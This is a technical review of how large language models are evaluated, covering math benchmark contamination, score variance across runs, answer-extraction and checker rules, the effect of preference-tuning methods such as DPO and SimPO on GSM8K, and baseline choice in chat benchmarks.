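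Tier 4 is also small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems because of errors. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly still loses the point, so even a model that solves every problem scores below 100%.

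*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is at the other extreme, with 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none. The test leaves plenty of room for progress, but it can't rank those four models.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Base models are trained on text from across the web, where many sites post old competition problems with full solutions. A contaminated model can sometimes reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out.

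*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving each model the first 60% of a problem's text and letting it continue, always taking the most likely next token. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model reproduced the remaining text exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
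| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only part of each question, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench serve as controls because they appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. The model's zero rates for completing the questions in these two tests show that it cannot generally guess how a competition problem continues.

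Completion rates also depend on how much of each problem the model is shown. With 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10.0%, probably because contest problems often end in stock phrases. A high completion rate is therefore evidence of contamination only if it is well above the rate on fresh problems. A low rate doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may have learned from a reworded copy.

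These results undercut some surprising claims about training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, but did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues reproduced this pattern, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers on MATH-500.

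That conclusion is probably right, but contamination wasn't the only difference between the two experiments, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the new problems gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Part of the original gain also came from format. The Qwen base models did much worse on questions in a chat format, and training removed that handicap.

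Contamination distorts a comparison of DPO and SimPO less than a comparison of models from different companies, because both methods start from the same checkpoint, with the same memorized text. But it can still favor one of them. If SimPO disturbs memorized solutions more than DPO does, it will lose points on MATH-500 without being any worse at mathematics.

One way to check whether contamination has inflated a method's gains is to compare its gains on an old test with those on a new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR and Oat-Zero, two models that other teams had made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, where Wu and colleagues found signs of contamination, the original model scored 20.7%, LIMR 30.7% and Oat-Zero 28.0%. On AIME 2025, the original scored 8.7%, LIMR 7.8% and Oat-Zero 8.8%.

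Scores may be lower in 2025 simply because the contest was harder that year. LIMR's missing gain is more suspicious, because the model would have scored about 14% on AIME 2025 if LIMR had improved the odds of a correct answer as much as it did on AIME 2024. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could choosing settings or checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores.

When no new contest is available, researchers can write new problems in the style of the old ones, as Scale AI did in 2024 with GSM1k, which is modeled on GSM8K. This works only if the new problems are no harder than the originals.

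Test makers can also withhold some solutions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of its problems, so Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the rest. In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%, the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. With 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers and 20 in Tier 4, neither gap is statistically significant.

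Whether a test is fresh depends on when the model was released. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after Qwen2.5 was released but before Qwen3 was. A comparison that starts from Qwen3 needs AIME 2026 or a newer test.

### How much a score moves between runs

Because models usually sample their answers, a trained model's score on a test differs from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this variation by running nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed.

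They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but the upper end of that range can't be right. Suppose a model has probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$, and its answers to the $n$ problems are independent. The standard deviation of a single run's score is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never more than ¼. For 30 problems the limit is 9.1 points, and for 40 it is 7.9. The 15 points are more likely the distance between the best and worst runs. In the main results table of the same paper, the standard deviations on AIME go up to 8.9 points, and most lie between 3 and 6. That is still a lot. With a standard deviation of 5, two runs of the same model differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time.

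Test settings also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by as much as 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation between runs. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tests. As with the training settings, the search for the best temperature should be equally thorough for every method and use problems outside the test.

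Models tuned to follow instructions did best with a mathematics-specific instruction in their own chat format, and they lost points without that format. A low limit on answer length also lowered scores, because it cut solutions off before the final answer. Such a limit will penalize whichever tuning method produces longer solutions.

The evidence on hardware is weaker. The same model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Some effect is plausible, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change one token and therefore the rest of a solution. But these scores were averages of about ten runs, and five such averages would typically spread over about 4 points by chance. Changing the evaluation software moved one model from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another at 26.6%. With three runs for each score, that drop could also be due to chance.

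### Gains that shrank on retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one set-up, with ten runs on the AIME and AMC sets and three on larger tests. Nine of the models were versions of R1-Distill-1.5B that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests for its three models. In the retest these models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, while R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, had improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where R1-Distill-1.5B scored 22.3%.

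This seems harsh on FastCuRL, another of the nine. It scored 36.3% and 27.0% on the two AIME sets and slightly beat DeepScaleR on AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. In its opening figure, the paper dismisses such gains because they fall within the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's individual runs. That range is too wide for judging an average of ten runs, which varies about a third as much as a single run. FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is 3.7 times the standard error from run-to-run variation.

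Some gains shrank in the retest, but those from fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models held up well. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct.

### More runs or more problems

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the luck in a model's answers, but it can't reduce the luck in which problems the contest organizers happened to set. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives a formula that separates the two. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) is about programming tests, but the formula holds for any test that marks answers 0 or 1. For $N$ problems and $R$ runs, the squared standard error is

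$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability across problems, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Only the second term shrinks as $R$ grows.

For example, R1-Distill-7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, so $\mu_w = 30 \times 0.063^2 = 0.119$. The two variances add up to $0.523 \times 0.477 = 0.249$, which leaves 0.130 for $\sigma_b^2$. The table shows what different designs would achieve with problems of this kind.

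| Problems | Runs | Answers to generate | Error from run-to-run luck (points) | Full standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Ten runs on 30 problems take as much compute as one run on 300, but the standard error is more than twice as large. That error includes the uncertainty from testing only 30 problems, so going beyond ten runs barely reduces it. Claims about mathematical ability need this full error, while the smaller error from run-to-run variation alone is right only for claims about those 30 problems. Extra runs help more when researchers compare two methods question by question.

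*Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centered models, reports three runs per test. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, and the most variable tests tended to be small, such as one with 100 questions. AIME 2024 scores in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points even when averaged over 32 answers per problem. That range is consistent with a single-run standard deviation of 6 points, since $6/\sqrt{32} \approx 1.1$.

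A small standard deviation between runs can make results look more reliable than they are. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) treats its results as statistically reliable because the gains are well above the standard deviation between runs, which was under 5 points on AIME. But *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which presents a test for models that process images, warns that repeated runs use the same problems and so miss the largest source of uncertainty, which is which problems were chosen.

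Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Ranking many similar models takes far more. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran each model 80 times on four competition sets. The ranking of 11 models by average accuracy settled after about 27 runs on BrUMO 2025 and 44 on HMMT 2025, but hadn't settled after 80 on AIME 2025. They also simulated two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. After 80 runs, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and separating the two by 1.96 standard errors took about 285 runs.

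Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings stabilize more slowly under pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Pass@k is higher than average accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse in a table. The Qwen3 models that averaged 53.5% had a pass@8 of 72.2% on the same answers.

Scores depend partly on the training seed, and sampling repeatedly from one trained model cannot measure that effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores on a 1,000-question test varied between training runs of the same recipe by about twice the sampling error. The models always gave their most likely answer, so none of this variation came from random sampling of answers. Sampling four times from each of five training runs is therefore better than sampling 20 times from one.

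For a small model that reasons at length, a reasonable design is to pool four 30-problem contests that postdate the model and run each of the five trained copies four times, which takes 2,400 answers per method. If results on these problems vary as they did for R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024, the error from randomly sampling answers falls to 0.7 points. The choice of 120 problems still contributes 3.3 points to each method's standard error, though part of that cancels when both methods answer the same problems.

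## Marking mathematical answers and telling lost ability from lost format

A mathematics score is the share of answers that a program accepted, which can be far from the share the model got right. The score also depends on the prompt, the length limit, the rule for extracting the final answer and the test for whether that answer matches the key. Preference tuning changes how a model writes, so it can change the score at any of these steps without changing which problems the model can solve.

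### The prompt and the token limit

A chat model is designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. Testers decide whether to use the template and how many worked examples to show first. On GSM8K they often show five or eight solved problems, each ending in four hash marks and the answer, as in `#### 18`. These examples show the model the format that the marking program requires. A model tuned on conversation may still end with a friendly sentence instead.

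Small changes to the prompt can have large effects on scores. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result covers only one model on one test, but it is reason enough to keep the examples and their order the same in any comparison.

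Verma also varied the token limit, which caps the length of a model's answer. On GSM8K, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and the model scored 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, the limit cut off 0.2% of answers, and the score was 93.2%. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed only seven of the 1,319 final answers. With reasoning mode on, the model scored 8.4% at 256 tokens, because its reasoning used up the limit before any answer appeared. The limit should therefore be high enough to cut off almost no answers from any of the models being compared.

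### Finding the answer in the text

Suppose a problem asks how much a baker earns from three trays of 12 rolls at €0.50 each. The correct answer is 18, and the model calculates it correctly but ends its response with `#### €18`. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program, has two rules for reading GSM8K answers. Its strict rule accepts only a number directly after the hash marks, so it finds no answer because of the euro sign and marks the response wrong. Its flexible rule takes the last number anywhere in the text, which is 18, and marks the response right.

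The flexible rule makes mistakes of its own, as other endings to the same solution show:

| End of the response | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | 18, right | 18, right |
| `#### €18` | no answer, wrong | 18, right |
| "The baker earns 18 euros." | no answer, wrong | 18, right |
| `#### 18`, then "Confidence: 95%" | 18, right | 95, wrong |

The confidence line comes from a real case. *vSkipper* (2026) presents software that runs models faster by skipping some of their layers. The original model broke the strict rule on a fifth of GSM8K problems. The layer-skipping version broke it on 9.2%, but on 2.9% it added a confidence figure that the flexible rule extracted as the answer. Skipping layers therefore appeared to raise the score by 5.3 points under the strict rule and lower it by 5.5 under the flexible one. A combined rule, which uses the flexible reading only when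 there is no strict one, gave a drop of 3.3 points. The combined rule is also a sensible default for comparing tuning methods, because the strict and flexible rules seldom fail on the same response.

Readers can learn little about what these rules do from their names. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers with three rules and got 90.4% for the last number, 87.9% for the number after the hash marks, and 54.6% for a looser search that often picked up intermediate results. In another of Verma's experiments, the same model with the same 512-token limit scored 92.0% under a rule also called strict. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), the strict rule looks for the phrase "The answer is". For each of three versions of a model, it found no answer in 227 to 266 test outputs, while the flexible rule missed at most one.

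Developers sometimes choose the marking rule after seeing how models score under it. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses a loose score for GSM8K because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. This choice helps a competitor's models, but the loose score only checks whether the correct answer appears as part of the model's answer. Taken literally, that check would accept 180 when the correct answer is 18.

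### Deciding whether two answers are equal

Once the program has an answer, it has to compare it with the key. This is fairly easy on GSM8K and AIME, where the keys are whole numbers, and much harder on MATH, where they include fractions, intervals and algebraic expressions. If the key is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a string comparison marks the answer wrong. A better checker then converts both to numbers and compares those. If that doesn't work, it uses an algebra program to check whether the difference between them simplifies to zero.

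Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations on answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their value. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One string-based checker rejected about a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals. Two configurations of the Math-Verify library rejected the correct answer "one half" when a full stop followed it, and for one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for any benchmark. But they show how a tuning method that gets a model to finish its sentences properly could lower its score.

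Xin also found a checker that was too lenient. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the key was 10,000 or more. Whole-number keys need an exact match.

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer from a real model, but they reject a fair number of right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. More than 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. *TinyV* (2025) lists typical correct answers that get rejected, such as an interval that ends in ∞ where the answer key has +∞. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers audited in the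 TinyV project were correct.

A language model can recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. Huang and colleagues found that this increased the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Using a language model for all the marking is riskier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500 in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

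The effect on a comparison depends on whether the errors fall equally on both methods. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, and the checker wrongly rejects a share $r$ of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share $w$ of incorrect ones, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w.$$

When $r$ and $w$ are the same for both methods, the measured gap is the true gap times $1-r-w$. With the MATH-500 rates, a true lead of 4 points would measure as 3.6 points under the rule checker and 2.0 under the model judge. Equal error rates shrink a difference but don't reverse it. Unequal rates can create a gap between equally accurate models. If two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the checker rejects 10% of one model's correct answers and 4% of the other's, the scores are 72.0% and 76.8%.

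### How the rule changed Li's results

The most dramatic example comes from Li, whose comparison of tuning methods reports GSM8K scores, in percent, under both of the Harness's rules:

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B starting checkpoint | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |
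| 7B KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, whether training appears to help depends on the marking rule. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO gained 7.4 and 5.8 points under the strict rule, but all three methods lost between 19 and 22 points under the flexible one. Li writes that supervised fine-tuning halved the gap between the two scores, from 52 points to 26. Most of that narrowing came from the fall in the flexible score, so it is weak evidence that formatting improved. The 3B checkpoint's poor formatting before training is also unexplained. A prompt without worked examples could well be the reason, but Li describes the prompts only for the other sizes (no examples at 0.5B, eight at 1.5B and 7B).

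At 7B, SimPO leads supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points under the strict rule and by 0.7 under the flexible one. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible score, so on at least 64 problems the model must have written the right answer after the hash marks and then carried on to another number. The flexible rule therefore underrates SimPO, and SimPO probably falls to fourth place under that rule because of a marking error. Li takes the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but perfect formatting would make the two scores equal.

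For supervised fine-tuning, the strict score is the one that is too low. A combined rule would probably give each model at least roughly the higher of its two scores. If no model gains much beyond that, SimPO would score about 86%, DPO 85% and supervised fine-tuning 80%. Format would then account for about 4 of the 9.4 points between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO's lead over DPO would shrink from 2 points to less than 1.

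Format may also explain much of the improvement over the starting checkpoint. Li's 7B checkpoint, which was already instruction-tuned, scored 75.8% under the strict rule. Huang and colleagues report 88.2% for the corresponding untuned base model, higher than every 7B score in Li's table. The comparison is loose because their prompts and marking differed from Li's, but it suggests that Li's best methods mostly recovered points lost to the test set-up.

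But format doesn't fully explain SimPO's lower GSM8K scores at 1.5B. At that size, each of the five methods has strict and flexible scores within 1.4 points of each other, and SimPO is at least 6 points behind the others under both rules. On MATH, the 1.5B SimPO model scored 26.7% and the DPO model 26.5%. SimPO's deficit at this size therefore seems specific to GSM8K, whose training problems supplied the preference pairs.

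### Does tuning on chat data harm mathematics?

Li's models learned from mathematical answers. Developers more often tune on general conversation, and then it matters whether mathematical ability suffers as a side effect. Meng and colleagues tested this in the appendix to their SimPO paper. They tuned four checkpoints on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and gave the models GSM8K with five worked examples. The scores are in percent:

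| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
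| R-DPO | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 36 tuned models. Some drops were tiny, such as DPO's 0.2 points on Mistral-Instruct, but DPO and SimPO each lost about 18 points or more on Llama-3-Instruct, far too large a drop to be explained by the choice of problems. ORPO gained 14 and 4 points on the two Base checkpoints but lost about 4 on each of the Instruct ones, although Meng and colleagues single it out as the method that kept its performance. SLiC-HF and CPO were steadier, losing no more than 2.1 points in any setting.

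The models may have scored lower because training on chat made them worse at arithmetic or at reasoning in several steps, or because they can still solve the problems but no longer put the answer where the program looks for it. Meng and colleagues give only one score per model, so their table can't separate the two explanations. The other five tests in the same appendix are multiple choice. Evaluators usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On one of them, MMLU, no method lost more than 2.7 points. GSM8K is the only one of the six where the model has to write out an answer, which fits the format explanation. But it also depends most on working through several steps, so lost skill fits nearly as well.

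Meng and colleagues suspect the training data, the training settings or a mismatch of chat templates. A model that learned during tuning to solve problems inside its template may do worse on a test without the template than a checkpoint that relies on the template less.

They also mention an account from the 2024 paper on the Smaug models. In that account, the cause is DPO's tendency to make even the chosen answers less likely, which is especially harmful when two solutions differ by a single token, as when one says 2 + 2 = 4 and the other 2 + 2 = 5. The remedy, called DPO-Positive or DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

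$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h_\theta(y_w))\,]\big)$$

In the earlier DPO example, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.47 whether the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −50 to −48 or dropped to −51. With $\lambda = 5$, the drop to −51 adds a penalty that cancels the whole gap and returns the loss to 0.69, while the rise to −48 adds no penalty and leaves the loss at 0.47.

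The SimPO table gives this account some support. SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO all include a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, and they gained an average of 1.3, 0.6 and 2.5 points respectively over the four settings. DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO have no such term, and their average losses were between 8 and 11 points. RRHF is an exception, since it has the term but still fell to 4.8% on Mistral-Base. DPOP and ORPO were also the two highest-scoring variants in Li's experiment at 1.5B, although neither lead was significant after correction. But a term that makes the model imitate good answers could also preserve their format, so these results don't rule out the format explanation.

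The source of the training answers may also explain ORPO's mixed record. The Base checkpoints were tuned on chosen answers from UltraFeedback, written by other, often stronger models. The Instruct checkpoints were tuned on pairs they had generated themselves. A model can learn some mathematics by imitating a stronger model's solutions, but probably not by imitating its own.

### Reasoning models that kept their scores

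Results from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, look quite different. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned three such models on UltraFeedback prompts, using each model's own answers ranked by a reward model, much as Meng and colleagues did with their Instruct checkpoints. They compared DPO and SimPO with their own method, BVPO, which mixes the DPO losses on answers with and without reasoning. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six tests: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

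| Model | Before tuning | SimPO | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.5 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The largest drop in any average was 0.1 points. A few individual scores fell, such as SimPO's at 7B on AIME 2025, from 40.3% to 38.2%, which is a small change for a test of 30 problems. The half-point gains don't mean much either, and each score comes from a single trained model. Still, a loss as large as the 18 points on Llama-3-Instruct would be obvious here, so tuning on chat data doesn't always hurt performance in mathematics.

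It's harder to say what protected these models. They had already learned from long worked solutions, and the reward model ranked only their final answers, not the reasoning before them, so training was less likely to favor one style of reasoning over another. The tests also differed, and Zhu and colleagues didn't include GSM8K. It would help to test their models on GSM8K and Meng and colleagues' models on MATH-500, marking both the same way.

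### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to mark the saved answers again under the strict, flexible and combined rules, which needs no new output from the models. If most of a drop disappears under the combined rule, the cause was format. The saved answers can also be used to count how many the token limit cut off and how many contain a second number after the marked answer.

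Testing for a template mismatch requires new runs of both the starting checkpoint and the tuned model, with and without the chat template. Both models' scores will probably change, so the important result is whether the gap between them closes with the template.

Someone should also read the failures. DPO's drop on Llama-3-Instruct is a net loss of 249 problems. A reader could take 100 random problems that the checkpoint solved and the tuned model missed, and count how many of the tuned model's responses still reach the right value. If 30 do, marking explains about 30% of those failures, give or take 9 points. It would help to read some problems that only the tuned model solved as well, because even two equally able models will disagree on many problems.

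If the Smaug account is right, tuning should lower the probability the model gives to correct solutions, which the experimenter can measure on a set of them before and after tuning. A fall would be consistent with the account but wouldn't prove it, because DPO often lowers these probabilities in models that perform well. A stronger test is to train again on the same pairs with the DPOP penalty and see whether the mathematics score recovers under the combined rule. The experimenter can also sample 16 answers to each problem. If the right solution still appears regularly on problems the tuned model usually misses, tuning has only made it rarer. If the model makes the same reasoning errors in nearly every sample, even with the right template and enough room to finish, it has most likely lost the skill.

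## Choosing a conversational benchmark and a baseline model

A chat score depends on the prompts, the baseline model, the judge and the rule for turning verdicts into a number. The main benchmarks differ on all four, and researchers often replace one part while keeping the benchmark's name. The baseline gets the least attention, although a poor baseline can hide or reverse a difference between two tuning methods.

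### How each benchmark produces its score

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs several chat benchmarks. The first four rows of the table come from its list of the benchmarks' original set-ups.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | usually none | GPT-4 | average grade from 1 to 10 |
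| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | the same GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini, or Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | win rate adjusted for style |
| Chatbot Arena, now Arena | whatever visitors ask | another model | the visitor | rating |

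MT-Bench scores barely separate tuning methods. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Instruct runs, nine methods scored between 6.2 and 6.6 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, while their raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 20.3% to 34.8%. SimPO had the highest MT-Bench score with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but IPO and SLiC-HF tied for first with the older GPT-4, where scores ranged from 7.5 to 7.8.

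On AlpacaEval 2, the judge names the better answer with a single token, m or M, and the software uses the probabilities of the two tokens as the judge's preference. Most papers also give a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. It judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Mahadik and colleagues counted each clear verdict three times and each tie as half a win. Suppose 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts: 100 clear wins, 250 slight wins, 100 ties, 350 slight losses and 200 clear losses. The weighted wins are 300 + 250 + 50 = 600 out of 1,600, or 37.5%. Without the extra weight, the win rate would be 40%.

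Arena-Hard then fits the Bradley-Terry model, using a strength for each language model instead of a reward for each answer. If every model has been compared only with the baseline, the fitted strengths reproduce the weighted win rates, so the ranking stays the same.

WildBench, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, has 1,024 tasks from real conversations between people and chatbots. The judge gets a checklist for each task and can either grade a single answer or compare two answers using five possible verdicts. The benchmark has three baseline models of different strengths.

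On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. The Bradley-Terry model is needed here because models face different opponents. The site, called LMArena for a time, launched in May 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by the time of one policy update. It is still active, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models in October 2026.

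The automatic benchmarks have fixed prompts, so contamination is a risk. Their usual judges are commercial models, and nobody can reproduce the old scores after the owner alters or withdraws the judge. Many researchers now use open judges. Lushtaku and colleagues had the open model Gemma 4 31B score the tested model's answer and the baseline's answer from 0 to 10, then converted the two scores, $s_m$ and $s_b$, into a preference of $\sigma(0.3(s_m - s_b))$. A score of 8 against 6 therefore counts as 0.65 of a win. Mahadik and colleagues also used open judges, and on Arena-Hard v2.0 and MT-Bench they replaced the standard baseline with each model's starting checkpoint. Readers can't compare either paper's scores with the official leaderboards.

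### How strong the baseline should be

Lushtaku and colleagues gave the same models four benchmarks, with Gemma as the judge throughout. These are the win rates in percent:

| Model | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (GPT-4) | Arena-Hard v2.0 (o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash) | MT-Bench (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78 | 81 | 50 | 85 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54 | 53 | 15 | 71 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 28 | 24 | 4 | 37 |
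| Tiny-Aya-Global | 15 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | 13 | 2 | 17 |

Tiny-Aya-Global is clearly ahead of Apertus-8B on AlpacaEval, where their 95% intervals don't overlap, but both score 2% on Arena-Hard v2.0. Arena-Hard v2.0 has harder prompts and stronger baselines, and the stronger baselines alone would have a similar effect. Suppose the judge prefers method A to method B 60% of the time, and win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. Against a baseline as good as B, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%, a gap of 50 prompts out of 500. Against a baseline that beats B 98% of the time, A wins 3% and B wins 2%, a gap of 5 prompts. A baseline that is far too weak also shrinks the gap, because both methods win nearly every prompt.

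In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of baseline affects rankings of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0. They had a judge model compare every pair of models and ranked the models from all the results. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and compared the resulting ranking with the full one. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs in a different order. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the full ranking, was almost as bad.

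On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, and a prompt on which two models both lose to the baseline doesn't help to compare them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts on it. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the best baseline by this measure. A model that wins 55% of the informative prompts needs 617 of them for 80% power, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts with o3 and 1,012 with o3-mini. Both figures exceed the 750 available, and both assume a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test needs about a quarter more prompts.

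These results measure agreement with the judge's own full ranking, which may be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar but noisier pattern when they used human votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst baseline when measured against the judge's ranking but the second-best when measured against the human one. o3 came last on both, so the case against using it as a baseline is solid.

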